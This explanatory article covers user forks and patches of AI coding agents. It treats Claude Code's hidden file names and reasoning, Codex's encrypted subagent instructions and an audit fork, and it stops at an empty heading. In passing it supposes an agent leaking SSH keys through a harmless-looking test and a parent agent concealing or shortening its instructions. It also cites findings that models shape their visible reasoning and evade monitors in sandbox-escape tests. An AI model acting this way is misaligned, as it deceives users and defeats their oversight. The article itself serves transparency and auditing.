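# Community forks and patches that restore or remove AI safety features

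## What is a fork, and which parts of an AI product can users change?

Community forks and patches are versions of AI software or models that people outside the developing company have altered. Some restore a feature that the developer removed, such as a display of what an AI agent is doing on the user's computer. Others remove a restriction that users dislike, such as a filter on the pictures an image generator will produce. People have made such changes to coding agents (programs that write and run code), personal assistants, image generators, language models and driver-assistance software. How much a change can achieve depends largely on whether the feature runs on the user's own computer or on the company's servers.

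### Forks, patches and their lookalikes

A fork is a separately developed copy of a project's code, and the original project is its upstream. The word used to have a narrower and more hostile meaning. DeVault (2019), in *What is a fork, really, and how GitHub changed its meaning*, compares the older kind of fork to a schism in a church. In such a fork, some contributors take the code, rename it and commit to maintaining it on their own, as when developers split libav from the video software ffmpeg. On GitHub, the dominant code-hosting site, a fork is any copy that a user makes with the fork button, usually to prepare a change for upstream. DeVault runs a competitor of GitHub and dislikes the newer usage, but the academic researchers Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020) describe the same shift in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* They distinguish hard forks, which start their own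 line of development, from social forks, which are public copies that people make mainly to contribute changes back, or just to keep.

Social forks are far more common. Zhou and colleagues found 15,306 hard forks on GitHub. In *Forking Without Clicking*, Pietri, Rousseau and Zacchiroli (2020) found that users had created 18.5 million of 41.4 million non-empty GitHub repositories as forks on the site (a repository holds a project's code and its history). The samples differ, but the gap is so wide that a GitHub project's fork count is poor evidence that anyone maintains a changed version, or even runs one. Some people fork a project to bookmark it. The line between the two types is also blurry. After interviewing 18 maintainers, Zhou and colleagues concluded that many hard forks grow slowly out of social forks without anyone planning them.

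A patch is a small change that someone applies on top of another person's program. Updating the program usually overwrites the patch, so the user has to reapply it each time. DeVault notes that many Linux distributors add their own patches to the version that Linus Torvalds publishes. Patching suits anyone who wants to change one thing and still get all of the original developer's future improvements. It is also usually the only option when the developer keeps the source code private, because the user has nothing to fork and can only alter the installed copy.

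Companion tools and mirrors resemble forks. A companion tool is a separate program that reads the logs another program writes. For example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can save transcripts of its sessions on the user's disk, and a companion tool could turn them into a readable history without altering Codex. A mirror is an unaltered copy at a second address, useful mainly if the first goes offline.

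Pietri and colleagues count two repositories as forks of each other if their histories share at least one commit (a recorded change) or, under a looser test, if their complete source trees were identical at some point. The looser test also covers cases where a developer copies all the files and starts a fresh history. A rewrite from scratch, which imitates what a program does without taking its code, fails both tests. By the looser test, 25.3 million of the repositories they studied were forks, 6.8 million more than GitHub's own records showed.

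A derivative model is the equivalent of a fork for the AI model itself. Someone makes one by downloading a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and changing them. Anyone can compare two versions of code line by line and see what changed, but differences in weights are harder to interpret. Researchers have had to develop statistical methods to infer which model descends from which.

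### The layers of an AI product

The client is the part of an AI product that runs on the user's machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the client and the model divide the work in Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex. The client adds instructions and a list of tools the model may use to the user's request, then sends it all to a server where the model runs. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to print a file. The client runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output to what it sent before, and sends everything back. This repeats until the model produces a final message.

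Every command the agent runs locally therefore passes through code on the user's own computer, and whoever can edit that code can decide what it displays, what it records and when it asks for approval. Anyone can edit an open-source client. Claude Code, Anthropic's rival to Codex, is closed-source. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* reserves all rights and forbids businesses that build Claude Code into their products from modifying it. Users can still alter the copy on their own computers, but they have no open-source licence to distribute the result.

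The next part is the instructions, text sent with the user's request that sets out how the model should behave. In Codex, much of this text is in the public code, and users can substitute another file through an ordinary setting. The client also supplies the instructions on when the model should ask for permission. However, according to Bolin, the server controls the content of the system message, which has the highest priority. In a closed client, the vendor writes the instructions and users can change only what the settings allow.

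Separate filters are programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. The vendor of a hosted model can run them on its own servers, where changes to the client can't affect them. Developers can also ship filters with public weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede that anyone with the weights can trivially disable these filters, but still recommend them because they prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated actors.

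A trained refusal, by contrast, is part of the weights, so there is no line of code to delete. While the weights are private, only the vendor can change them, though some vendors let customers train a model further through their own service. Once the weights are public, anyone with the hardware and skill can retrain the model. Tse and colleagues describe safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after release, but further training can undo it, sometimes unintentionally. Modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so far fewer people can do it, but anyone who succeeds can share the result, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

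The last part is the vendor's servers, where the company can check requests, withhold answers and suspend accounts. Users can't change these servers by editing the client, but they can switch to others. The server address in Codex CLI is a setting, and InfoQ (2026) notes that the client works with any model behind a compatible interface, including open models on the user's own hardware. However, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

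| Layer | Closed client, closed model | Open-source client, closed model | Public weights, run by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client code | Vendor; users can patch their own copy | Anyone | Depends on the client the user picks |
| Instructions | Vendor, apart from user settings | Anyone, except for the server's system message | Anyone |
| Separate filters | Vendor | Vendor for filters on its servers; anyone for filters in the client | Anyone |
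| Trained weights | Vendor | Vendor | Anyone with the hardware and skill |
| Vendor's servers | Vendor | Vendor; users can connect to a different server | Play no part |

### Safeguards, oversight features and data collection

A safeguard limits what a system will do. Filters and trained refusals are safeguards, and so is a sandbox, which confines an agent to certain files or cuts it off from the network. An oversight feature, such as a running list of the agent's actions or a stop button, lets a person see, check or stop what a system does. A permission prompt is both, since it holds the agent back and shows the user what the agent is about to do. Unlike filters, oversight features work only if somebody pays attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, warns of "automation bias", people's tendency to trust an automated system more than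 it deserves.

Data collection is separate from safeguards, although users often remove both in the same fork. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code* page, the company collects usage data (such as whether a user accepts or rejects suggested code), the associated conversations, and bug reports. Switching this off protects the user's privacy but does not loosen any limit on the agent or show the user anything new. When a fork removes both data collection and a safeguard, researchers cannot tell from its download figures which change people wanted.

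Data collection differs from oversight in who receives the information. Codex can export a log of prompts, approval decisions and tool results. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this export as off by default and meant for teams that want to audit their own usage. The export is a form of oversight, even though it uses ordinary telemetry. The distinction is less clear when the vendor receives the data, because vendors also monitor traffic to catch misuse. A vendor that hosts the model can still see requests from a fork without telemetry, because they have to reach its servers.

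### What licences permit

An open-source licence lets anyone do things that copyright would otherwise reserve for the owner. Zhou and colleagues note that such licences codified the right to create a hard fork. OpenAI publishes Codex CLI under Apache 2.0, one of the most common open-source licences. According to a plain-language summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, anyone may use, modify and redistribute the software, including commercially, provided they include the licence, preserve the existing notices and mark the files they changed. These terms make no exception for safety features, so a fork may delete a permission prompt.

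The permission covers only what the company has released. OpenAI lists the command-line client and its development kit as open source, but not the extension for code editors or the web version. The models behind these products are closed.

Licences for weights vary more. Most developers of downloadable models release the weights without the training data or training code, and some attach conditions, though people often call all such models "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Meta's Llama models typically do not count as open source, partly because of their restrictive terms. The research collaboration BigScience released BLOOM with its weights, data and code, but with limits on use. A weight licence can thus forbid particular uses, which Apache 2.0 does not do. It is unclear whether anyone can enforce such a ban, and Tse and colleagues observe that uploaded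 derivatives do not reliably keep the restrictions.

### An open client with a closed model

Codex CLI combines an open client with closed models. According to the *Complete Codex CLI reference*, its default model by late November 2026 was GPT-6.2 Sol. Four features show how much a group of users could change by forking Codex CLI.

Users could restore or remove a list of the files the agent reads. The client runs the agent's local commands, so it can print the file names it has access to, but the list may be incomplete. If the agent starts a script that opens forty files, the client has access only to the command and the script's output, which may not include the file names. A complete list would need help from the operating system.

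Users can also change the permission prompt. Codex has two local controls: a sandbox, which by default keeps the agent from using the network or writing outside the current project, and an approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. A fork could make the agent ask more often or never. Users can already turn the prompts off in the official version, and OpenAI documents how, though it advises against running with neither prompts nor sandbox. A fork would add a different default for people who install it and never open the settings.

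The forkers cannot remove the model's trained refusals. OpenAI trains its coding models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and the weights that contain this training never leave its servers. The forkers could rewrite the instructions sent with a request, which may change the model's behaviour somewhat. Even security professionals whom OpenAI has vetted get reduced refusals only when OpenAI's access programme is switched on for the request.

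A fork also could not lift a server-side block. OpenAI runs additional automated checks on some requests about cybersecurity and biology, which can delay or withhold an answer. A series of risky-looking requests can trigger checks on everything an account sends to certain models. For programmers who call its models directly, the company can also return an error and temporarily revoke access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes these safeguards as separate from the sandboxing in Codex. A fork could reword the error message but could not produce the missing answer.

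Adding restrictions is easier than removing them. The same group could write a client that doesn't send certain requests or run certain commands, even if the model and the server would allow them. To remove a restriction, they must control the layer that enforces it. They could avoid OpenAI's refusals and blocks by connecting their fork to an open-weight model, but that would be a different model with its own training, and they would lose whatever the closed one does better.

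Changes to AI products can therefore restore or remove safeguards and oversight features. Restoring includes adding a feature that the original never had. Users can often do this with just an open client, as long as the information still reaches their machine. Removing includes weakening a feature as well as taking it out, and users can do this most extensively when the weights are public. A single fork can do both, for instance by bringing back the list of files and dropping the permission prompt in the same release.

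## What happened when Claude Code stopped naming the files it read?

Until January 2026, Claude Code listed each file the agent opened and the number of lines it had read. Anthropic then replaced the list with a count, such as "Read 3 files", and moved the names behind a keyboard shortcut. This changed the default of an oversight feature but not what the agent could do. Within weeks, some users had built tools to restore the names.

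### Anthropic's reasons

The count replaced the file names in version 2.1.20, which Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates to 27 January. The entry does not mention the missing names. Its closest item is a change to the summary line's tense, which would be present while the agent was reading and past once it had finished. Some users filed bug reports, and a blogger called Yoshi attacked the change in a post, according to Sawers's *Claude Code hid file-access data* (2026). On 11 February the complaint reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where WXLCKNO's thread *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down* (2026) drew 393 comments.

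Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied there under the name bcherny. He mainly argued that agents now work for much longer. When Anthropic first released Claude Code, the model could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days. Cherny wrote that a long run produces so much output that users struggle to find the edits and commands they care about. The terminal, the text-only window where Claude Code runs, makes this worse because it has one font size and sometimes draws text slowly. He wanted the program to show a summary and let people ask for more.

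Cherny added that Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before its release, and that most users preferred it. He gave no figures, and one commenter found the claim very hard to believe. Anthropic's staff are also an unusual test group, since they know the product far better than most customers do. Still, some people outside the company did prefer the new display. One user who ran five or more agents all day welcomed the shorter output because nobody could follow that many agents step by step. That user tested the results instead.

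Commenters were less receptive to the point about slow terminals. Several replied that terminals have handled large amounts of text for decades, and blamed Anthropic's drawing code, which uses React, a framework made for web interfaces. Cherny said Anthropic had recently rewritten this code and could now show more at once. The objection doesn't undermine his main argument, though, because a faster terminal doesn't help a reader who can't keep up.

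When someone asked why the program printed a count at all, he replied that Anthropic didn't want to hide everything. He wrote that the company might hide more as models became more capable and more trusted, but that he didn't think they were there yet.

### What users did with the names

For many users, the names mattered most at the start of a task. A chief technology officer with a large codebase, who replied to Cherny, saw the agent go wrong at least once a day. Files with "payment" in their names could belong to unrelated parts of the business, and the agent would pick the wrong ones. Because an agent starts by choosing files, this user could catch the mistake from the first few names. The user wanted to see them for about three seconds before moving on to other work.

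Cherny's point about longer runs arguably makes this check more valuable. If an agent works for an hour, a mistake in the first few seconds can waste the whole hour. The wasted work also costs money, because AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Another user reported saving thousands of tokens by interrupting the agent after seeing what it was reading. The count didn't help with this, since "Read 3 files" appears whether the agent has opened the right three files or the wrong ones.

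Users disagreed more about security. One had seen Claude Code read a file of SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and had reported the problem to Anthropic on 8 January. This user wrote that the extent of the problem would have gone unnoticed without the file name on the screen. Another commenter thought it hopeless to rely on spotting one line in a stream of output. An agent trying to leak a key could write a harmless-looking test that read the key and sent it away, and the file name would never appear. A third replied that people who run servers still keep logs, even though logs don't stop an attack.

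The third commenter has the stronger argument, though it has limits. Showing a file's name can't prevent a leak, because the agent has already opened the file by the time the name appears. For secrets the user knows about, a rule that blocks access is stronger, and Anthropic lets users write such rules for particular files or folders. The display helps with files that nobody thought to put in a rule. Anthropic has itself treated an incomplete display as a security flaw. In April 2026, it fixed a fault that could hide part of a multi-line command from the user if the first line was a comment.

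The change affected blind users most. One person who replied to Cherny, the chief technology officer of an accessibility company, used a screen reader, software that speaks the text on the screen. A sighted user can skim past irrelevant output, but a screen reader reads it out line by line. For this user, the count gave too little information and the full output gave far too much, while the old list of file names had been about right. By June 2026 Anthropic had added a screen-reader setting that removes decorative borders and animations, though its description does not mention file names.

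### The change to verbose mode

Anthropic first responded to the complaints by changing "verbose mode". This setting had shown nearly everything, including the model's reasoning and the transcripts of subagents, which are helper agents that handle parts of a job for the main agent. Users who wanted only the file names had to see all the other output too. Anthropic reduced verbose mode to file paths and search patterns and put the remaining detail behind the shortcut Ctrl+O. Cherny promised to trim the subagent output in the next day's release.

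The revised verbose mode was close to what the objectors had asked for, but its name was misleading. Many people in the thread kept rejecting it because of what it used to show, and Cherny had to explain the change repeatedly. He conceded that Anthropic should probably have renamed it. The change also caused problems for people who used the old verbose mode. Some had relied on it to find faults, and one had scripts that saved its output. Another user complained that the Ctrl+O view did not update live.

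Several people asked for a simple on-off switch for file names. As of June 2026, Anthropic's list of settings had no switch for file names alone, though it had switches for the tips beside the progress indicator and for messages about how long a turn took.

A second remedy came on 17 February with version 2.1.45. According to Anthropic, the current file or search pattern would now appear beneath the summary line while the agent was working. By default, this restored much of users' ability to check early on what the agent was reading. It did not restore the lasting record of files read, because the name disappeared when the agent finished reading, leaving only the count.

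Verbose output was still off by default in June 2026. By then, users could also choose a "focus" view that shows only the agent's final message, and Anthropic had adjusted the model to write fuller summaries for people who use it. None of the changes that Anthropic (2026) lists for 30 October to 10 November restores the file names by default.

### Three ways to get the names back

Users had no licence to publish a fork of Claude Code, even after its source leaked, so they altered their own copies or built tools that ran alongside them.

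*Show File in Collapsed Read* is a patch to the installed program. It adds the three paths in brackets to a line such as "Read 3 files", and adds the text the agent searched for to a line about a search. *Show File in Collapsed Read* explains that Claude Code already displayed this information while the agent was reading and discarded it when the line collapsed, so the patch only had to keep it on the screen.

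The hard part was finding where to make the change, because Anthropic distributed the program as minified code, in which a tool has replaced the programmers' names with short, meaningless ones that can differ from one version to the next. The patch therefore looks for three pieces of text that occur together only in the function that draws the summary line. It then finds which short names stand for the list of files and the search terms, and adds two small pieces of code that print them. This method works across many updates, but somebody still has to repair a patch like this when Anthropic reorganises the code.

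The patch shows less than the old display did. If the agent has read more than three files, the patch prints only the last file's name and the number of others. A user who comes back after the agent has read twenty files sees one name and "+ 19 more", which is little help in checking whether the agent opened a file of passwords.

The customisation tool tweakcc also edits the installed copy, but it has a much wider purpose. Users can choose colour themes, reword the progress messages and rewrite parts of the instructions that the client sends to the model. The tool saves these choices so that users can reapply them after an update overwrites the program. Someone who already uses such a tool can make one more change to the display with very little effort. But users have to trust the tool's developer, because anyone who edits a coding agent's client could also edit its permission prompts, and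 few users will read the code to check.

A third project, claude-devtools, reads the log of each session as Claude Code writes it to a folder on the user's disk, without modifying Claude Code itself. Sawers says it reconstructs the agent's reads, writes and searches in a separate window. It also shows edits line by line, breaks down token use, and separates the work of subagents, which is hard to follow in a terminal. Its developer wanted more detail than the bare count but less than the verbose output.

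Reading the logs with a separate program has two advantages over patching. An update can't overwrite the program, and the user can review old sessions that nobody watched. But the tool works only if Anthropic keeps writing the logs in a form outsiders can read. Anthropic also deletes session files after 30 days by default, and users can turn logging off. People who wanted to glance at the first few file names would have to keep a second window open.

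All three approaches worked because the file names were still on the user's computer. Anthropic had stopped the client from printing the path, but the client still used it to open the file and still wrote it to the log. The log may even have become more complete, because the day after the count appeared, Anthropic released a version that steers the model towards the built-in tools for reading and editing files instead of general shell commands. A built-in tool clearly records each path, which a script may not.

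### How many people used them

The available numbers suggest that a modest number of users cared about the names, and that far fewer installed something to restore them. *Show File in Collapsed Read* gives 184 reactions (one-click responses, usually a thumbs-up) on the GitHub request to bring the names back. For comparison, one person who replied to Cherny in February counted 2,550 upvotes on the most popular request, which asked Claude Code to support a file format for instructions that rival agents share, and 563 on the second most popular.

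Fewer figures are available for the tools, and Sawers gives no number of users for claude-devtools. In June 2026 one patch dedicated to the display had 21 stars on GitHub, while a request to show the model's reasoning had 195 reactions. The two numbers measure different things, since installing a patch is slower and riskier than clicking a thumbs-up. But the gap is large enough to suggest that most people who wanted a change waited for Anthropic to make it.

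Even an accurate star count would not show how many people use a patch, because people star projects they never install and use programs without starring them. A star also remains after the user abandons the tool or moves to a version of Claude Code on which it no longer works. Stars for tweakcc are even harder to interpret, because someone who stars it may only want a different colour theme. *Show File in Collapsed Read* is one of a set of patches and is on by default, so some people must have it without having looked for it, and the star count for a dedicated patch would not include them.

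Low uptake is also only weak evidence that users were content. Anyone annoyed by the count could turn on the new verbose mode, which took less effort than a patch and carried no risk. Others talked about switching to a rival. One user in the Hacker News thread had been about to pay for a more expensive Claude plan but decided to look at competitors instead.

### The missing reasoning text

Users separately complained that the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do, was hidden. Some had read this text for the same reason they read the file names. One wrote in reply to Cherny that the model often wrote that it needed to look at several things and then did not look at them. This user could step in when both the plan and the actions were visible, but with the reasoning hidden, could not see the mismatch until the work came out wrong.

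Anthropic went further with the model's reasoning than with the file names, leaving it out by default. *Claude Code Configuration*, a set of personal notes on the program's settings, dates the change to version 2.1.69, released on 5 March 2026. In April, Cherny explained that Claude Code now sent the server an instruction to omit the reasoning, since most people didn't look at it. This saved the time it took to summarize the reasoning. He called the change "UI-only", meaning it affected the user interface and not how much the model reasoned, and pointed to a setting that reverses it.

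That description is accurate for the model but understates the effect on the user. The file names had disappeared from the screen but stayed in the logs, whereas the reasoning disappeared from both. *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* found that the logs contained an encrypted signature of about 600 characters instead of the reasoning, and only Anthropic had the key. A log reader such as claude-devtools therefore cannot display the reasoning. *Claude Code Configuration* also warns that a program that analyses the logs may find less text and wrongly report that the model has started thinking less.

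Changes to the display can also have unintended effects. Anthropic has described a bug that kept removing the model's earlier reasoning from a session, leaving the agent with less and less memory of why it had made its choices. Users noticed that it was forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic's engineers struggled to reproduce the bug, partly because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. They missed it even when they tested the version that customers used.

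A user who turns the reasoning back on gets a summary of it. According to *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, the full text requires an enterprise agreement with Anthropic. A summary can still reveal a mistaken assumption or a plan that the agent then drops, but it may omit the detail that would have worried the reader, who can't check it against the original.

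Sometimes there is no reasoning to summarise, because Claude Code can let the model decide at each turn how much to think. Cherny examined one user's sessions in which the model had invented details, including a version number and a list of software packages. The model had produced no reasoning on those turns, while the turns with a lot of reasoning were correct. He suggested using a setting that forces a fixed amount of thinking while Anthropic investigated. Restoring the display would not have shown this user why the model invented the details, but a blank before a confident answer could have warned them.

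Reasoning text can also be a poor guide when it exists. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also reported that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A suspicious passage is therefore more informative than a clean one, because a model can reach a decision without writing down how.

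In tests where researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute judged that no other method could yet fully replace reading models' visible reasoning. A list of file names is also a record of actions, so it can show that an agent opened a file of passwords but not whether it did so by mistake.

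## Can a fork restore information that the vendor's servers withhold?

Users could restore Claude Code's file names because the names were still on their own disks. OpenAI's Codex is a harder case, even though its client is open source and anyone may publish a changed version. Since June 2026, the client has received some messages between Codex's agents only in encrypted form. A fork can display whatever the client receives, but it cannot make these messages readable.

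### What disappeared from the history

When Codex uses subagents, the main agent, or parent, writes an instruction for each one, and each subagent works in a separate session. One might change the login code while another updates the tests, and the parent then assembles the results. The parent has three tools, for starting a subagent, sending it a message and giving it another task.

Codex used to save these instructions as ordinary text in the session history on the user's disk. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) gives the example of a parent telling a subagent to review changes to the login code and report anything they broke. After the update, the history holds only ciphertext, a string of characters that nobody can read without the key. An instruction now takes this route:

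1. The parent model, which runs on OpenAI's servers, writes the instruction.
2. The Responses API, the service that connects Codex to the models, encrypts the instruction before sending it to the user's computer.
3. The client saves the ciphertext, leaves the field for readable text empty, and starts the subagent.
4. The client sends the same ciphertext back to OpenAI as the subagent's task.
5. The server decrypts it and passes the readable instruction to the model that acts as the subagent.

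Only OpenAI holds the key. *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* (Vaughan, 2026), an article on a blog about Codex, notes that this is not end-to-end encryption in the usual sense. In an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, the two people talking can read the messages and the company that carries them can't. In Codex, OpenAI runs the models at both ends, and the customer's computer carries messages that the customer can't read.

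Users can still see the rest of the record, including when a subagent started, which tools and commands it ran, what output it got, which files it changed and what result it returned. But if a subagent deletes the wrong file, they can't tell whether the parent agent gave it a bad instruction or it misinterpreted a good one. Rewriting the parent's standing instructions might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

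Vaughan also raises the security problem that a reviewer can't check whether the parent passed a password or an access key to a subagent. This risk is probably smaller than it sounds, because the parent can pass on only what it has already seen. The local history still shows the files and command output it read, so a reviewer can work out what it could have passed on. The secret would also go to the same company's servers, which already had it.

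Codex already kept some text from users before June. The model's reasoning arrived as ciphertext, and so did the compressed summary that replaces the early part of a long conversation. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning too. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes an error message that revealed that the reasoning blocks also carry a cryptographic signature, which lets a server detect whether anyone has altered a block on its way through the client.

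*Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that encrypting the instructions went further than encrypting the reasoning, because reasoning records how one model reached an answer, while an instruction sets another agent to work. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since reasoning also leads to actions. Still, giving a subagent a task is an action the parent takes, like running a command, and Codex continues to show users the commands.

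### Which models require encryption

OpenAI merged the change into Codex's public code on 5 June and released it three days later in version 0.138.0. The change applied only to MultiAgentV2, a new protocol for communication between agents. The older protocol still used readable text, so at first the encryption affected only people who had turned on the new one.

That changed on 14 July with version 0.144.4. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that this version included a model catalogue that assigned the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, to the new protocol. Users could still set the protocol to "off" in their configuration file, but the catalogue overrode the setting. The smallest model, Luna, stayed on the old protocol and its instructions remained readable. On the same day, OpenAI merged another change that removed the task text from Codex's list of running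 agents.

Sources differ on whether the older GPT-5.5 still forces encryption. Vaughan lists it as another model that does, based on a bug report from 4 July. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* also reports that users could not turn encryption off for a while, but adds that OpenAI had apparently moved the model back to readable instructions. The Decoder is more likely to be right about mid-July because it describes a change made after the problem first appeared.

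Luna was the simplest choice for anyone who needed a readable history, though it was a weaker model. The bug report about GPT-5.5 pointed to a second option. Because the catalogue is part of the client, a user can supply a different one that assigns Sol or Terra to the old protocol. This avoids the requirement only as long as OpenAI's servers accept the old protocol for those models.

Encryption also introduced faults that no fork could repair. The Decoder reports that several developers saw tasks fail because the server could not decrypt the instruction, sometimes even when the parent and the subagent used the same model. Users can fix most faults in an open-source program by editing the code, but this step runs on OpenAI's servers, and the client has only a string that it can't interpret.

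### Remizov's fork

Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, made the main request to restore the instructions. In *Regression*, filed on Codex's GitHub page as issue #28058 on 13 June, Remizov (2026) traced the loss to the change of 5 June. Remizov proposed that OpenAI keep sending the subagent encrypted instructions but also save a readable copy on the user's machine.

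Remizov also built a working version. The fork has three modes, which differ in what the subagent's model receives and what the user can read afterwards.

| Mode | Sent to the subagent | Kept in the local history |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Encrypted with audit | Ciphertext | Ciphertext and a readable copy |
| Plaintext | Readable instruction | Readable instruction |

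The first mode matches OpenAI's default. In the second, the fork shows the readable task in the parent's window and keeps it in the saved history. It also labels messages in a subagent's history with their sender and preserves them when the user closes and later resumes a session.

The fork can't decrypt the ciphertext, so it gets the readable copy from the parent model. As Vaughan explains, the fork adds a second field to the form that the parent fills in when it delegates a task. The parent writes the real instruction in the first field, which OpenAI's service encrypts, and a readable version in the second, which the service doesn't encrypt. The second field is called "task_message" when the parent is starting a subagent. The client saves both versions and forwards only the ciphertext.

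The copy is therefore the parent's own account of the instruction it sent to the subagent. The fork rejects an empty copy and limits each message to 8 KiB, roughly 8,000 characters of English. Vaughan describes no check that the copy matches the instruction, and the client can't perform one because it can't read the instruction.

A model that has to write the same instruction twice may shorten the second version without intending to deceive, and the sentence it drops could be the one that explains a failure. Suppose the copy reads "update the tests for the new login system", while the instruction also allows the subagent to delete tests that no longer pass. A user who finds half the tests missing would blame the subagent for something the parent agent had permitted. Deliberate concealment is also a concern, given what the UK AI Security Institute found about models' control over their visible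 reasoning.

A user could roughly check the parent's copy of the instruction by comparing its length with the ciphertext's. Ciphertext is usually about as long as the text inside it or somewhat longer, so a one-line copy beside a very long ciphertext would be suspicious. The user could also have the subagent begin its output by repeating its instruction, since the subagent reads the decrypted text and its output is not encrypted. Matching accounts from two agents in separate sessions would be better evidence than the parent's copy alone. But the subagent might summarise too, and OpenAI could train its models not to repeat such instructions.

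Only OpenAI could make the copy dependable, because a fork has no access to the instruction before OpenAI's server encrypts it. The server could return the readable text alongside the ciphertext. Users would still have to trust OpenAI, but they would no longer depend on a model to describe its own conduct. The server could instead send a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text changes, and the client could compare it with the hash of the parent's copy.

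The plaintext mode avoids the matching problem because only one version of the instruction exists and the client saves the text it forwards. It gives better evidence than the audit mode, but it works only if OpenAI's servers accept readable instructions for the chosen model.

Vaughan (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, calls the audit mode "architecturally sound" because it separates a message's delivery from its record. That is a fair judgement of the software, but as evidence the copy is closer to an employee's note of a phone call than to a recording. It will probably be accurate enough for everyday debugging most of the time, but an investigator who suspects the parent agent has much less reason to rely on it.

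Vaughan also presents the missing instructions as a legal problem. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Vaughan argues that ciphertext leaves a gap in that record. The argument probably applies to few Codex users, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not writing software. EU negotiators also agreed in May 2026 to postpone these requirements until December 2027. Companies in regulated industries, probably including payment services, may have stricter rules of their own. By mid-July, OpenAI had not disclosed whether its compliance service for large customers keeps readable copies of the instructions.

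The issue had drawn 27 interactions by 27 July, far fewer than the request for Claude Code's file names. The number of people who run Remizov's fork is unknown. Many Codex users never use subagents, and those who do can mostly judge the work by its results, so the loss could be serious for the people it affected and still draw little response.

### Other ways to get a readable record

Vaughan suggests several methods that don't require a fork, but some cannot work as described. One uses a hook, a small script that Codex runs before or after the agent uses a tool, to copy the instruction before encryption. Another makes Codex ask for approval before it starts a subagent, so that the user can read the instruction in the approval prompt. Both require the client to have the readable text at some point. Since OpenAI encrypts the instruction before sending it to the client, the hook or approval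 prompt would contain only the ciphertext and a few unencrypted details, such as the task name. Vaughan acknowledges this limit for hooks.

Users can also tell the parent to write a note in a file before it delegates anything. This produces a record without changing the client, but the note has the same weakness as Remizov's copy. The parent can also omit the note and still delegate, whereas the fork rejects a delegation if the copy is missing.

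The most reliable method is to avoid OpenAI's delegation tools. A user can run one Codex session to plan the work, save its answer to a file, and have a separate program send parts of that answer as ordinary requests to a second session, which acts as the subagent. The user can read the instructions because they reach the user's computer as normal output and leave it as normal prompts. The user can also edit or block them before the second session acts on them, which the old history did not allow.

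A fork could build the same arrangement into the client by replacing OpenAI's delegation tool with its own. This would not recover any encrypted messages, but it could produce a complete record of new messages. Somebody would have to build and test the coordination that OpenAI provides. The replacement may also divide up tasks less effectively if OpenAI has trained its models to work especially well with its own tools.

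### OpenAI's reasons and reply

OpenAI gave no reason when it made the change, and outsiders have proposed several. The most common guess is that OpenAI wanted to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Instructions to subagents would be useful for this because they show how a strong model breaks up a large job. The Decoder calls the idea plausible and notes recent suspicions that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

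The Decoder calls privacy an equally plausible reason. OpenAI's service already encrypts some intermediate data and has the client hold it between requests, so that OpenAI need not store a readable copy on its servers. This explains why ciphertext passes through the user's computer, but not why the user gets no readable copy, since text on the user's own disk adds nothing to what OpenAI stores. Preventing distillation is a better explanation for the missing copy, although OpenAI may not have considered people who read their logs.

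A third possibility is that OpenAI wanted to stop attackers from tricking a subagent into revealing the parent's instructions. Encryption would be a weak defence against this, because the subagent still receives the instructions in readable form and encryption doesn't stop it from repeating them in its output.

OpenAI's reason for hiding the text matters for Remizov's proposal. Adding a local copy would have little downside if OpenAI is concerned about privacy, but if it is concerned about distillation, an accurate copy would give rivals the text it is trying to hide. Vaughan suggests that a readable audit field could coexist with whatever protection OpenAI wants, but this is true only if the copy leaves out whatever OpenAI considers valuable, which would make it less useful to the person reading it.

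Vaughan's accounts of OpenAI's reply conflict. On 17 July, Vaughan wrote that OpenAI had not replied. On 25 July, citing the technology magazine InfoWorld, Vaughan wrote that an OpenAI contributor had declined the request and said that "the protocol remains under development". Two days later, Vaughan reported in *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026) that the issue was still open without an official response. These accounts are compatible if Vaughan did not count a contributor's comment as an official response, but the last article doesn't mention the comment.

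OpenAI had not adopted the proposal by late July. A release on 21 July included work to stabilise the new protocol, which gives the reported explanation some support. But OpenAI had already made that protocol compulsory for its two larger GPT-5.6 models, so customers were relying on it while its record-keeping was unfinished. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since added a readable copy, or whether the GPT-6 models also require encrypted instructions.

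### Grok Build's uploads

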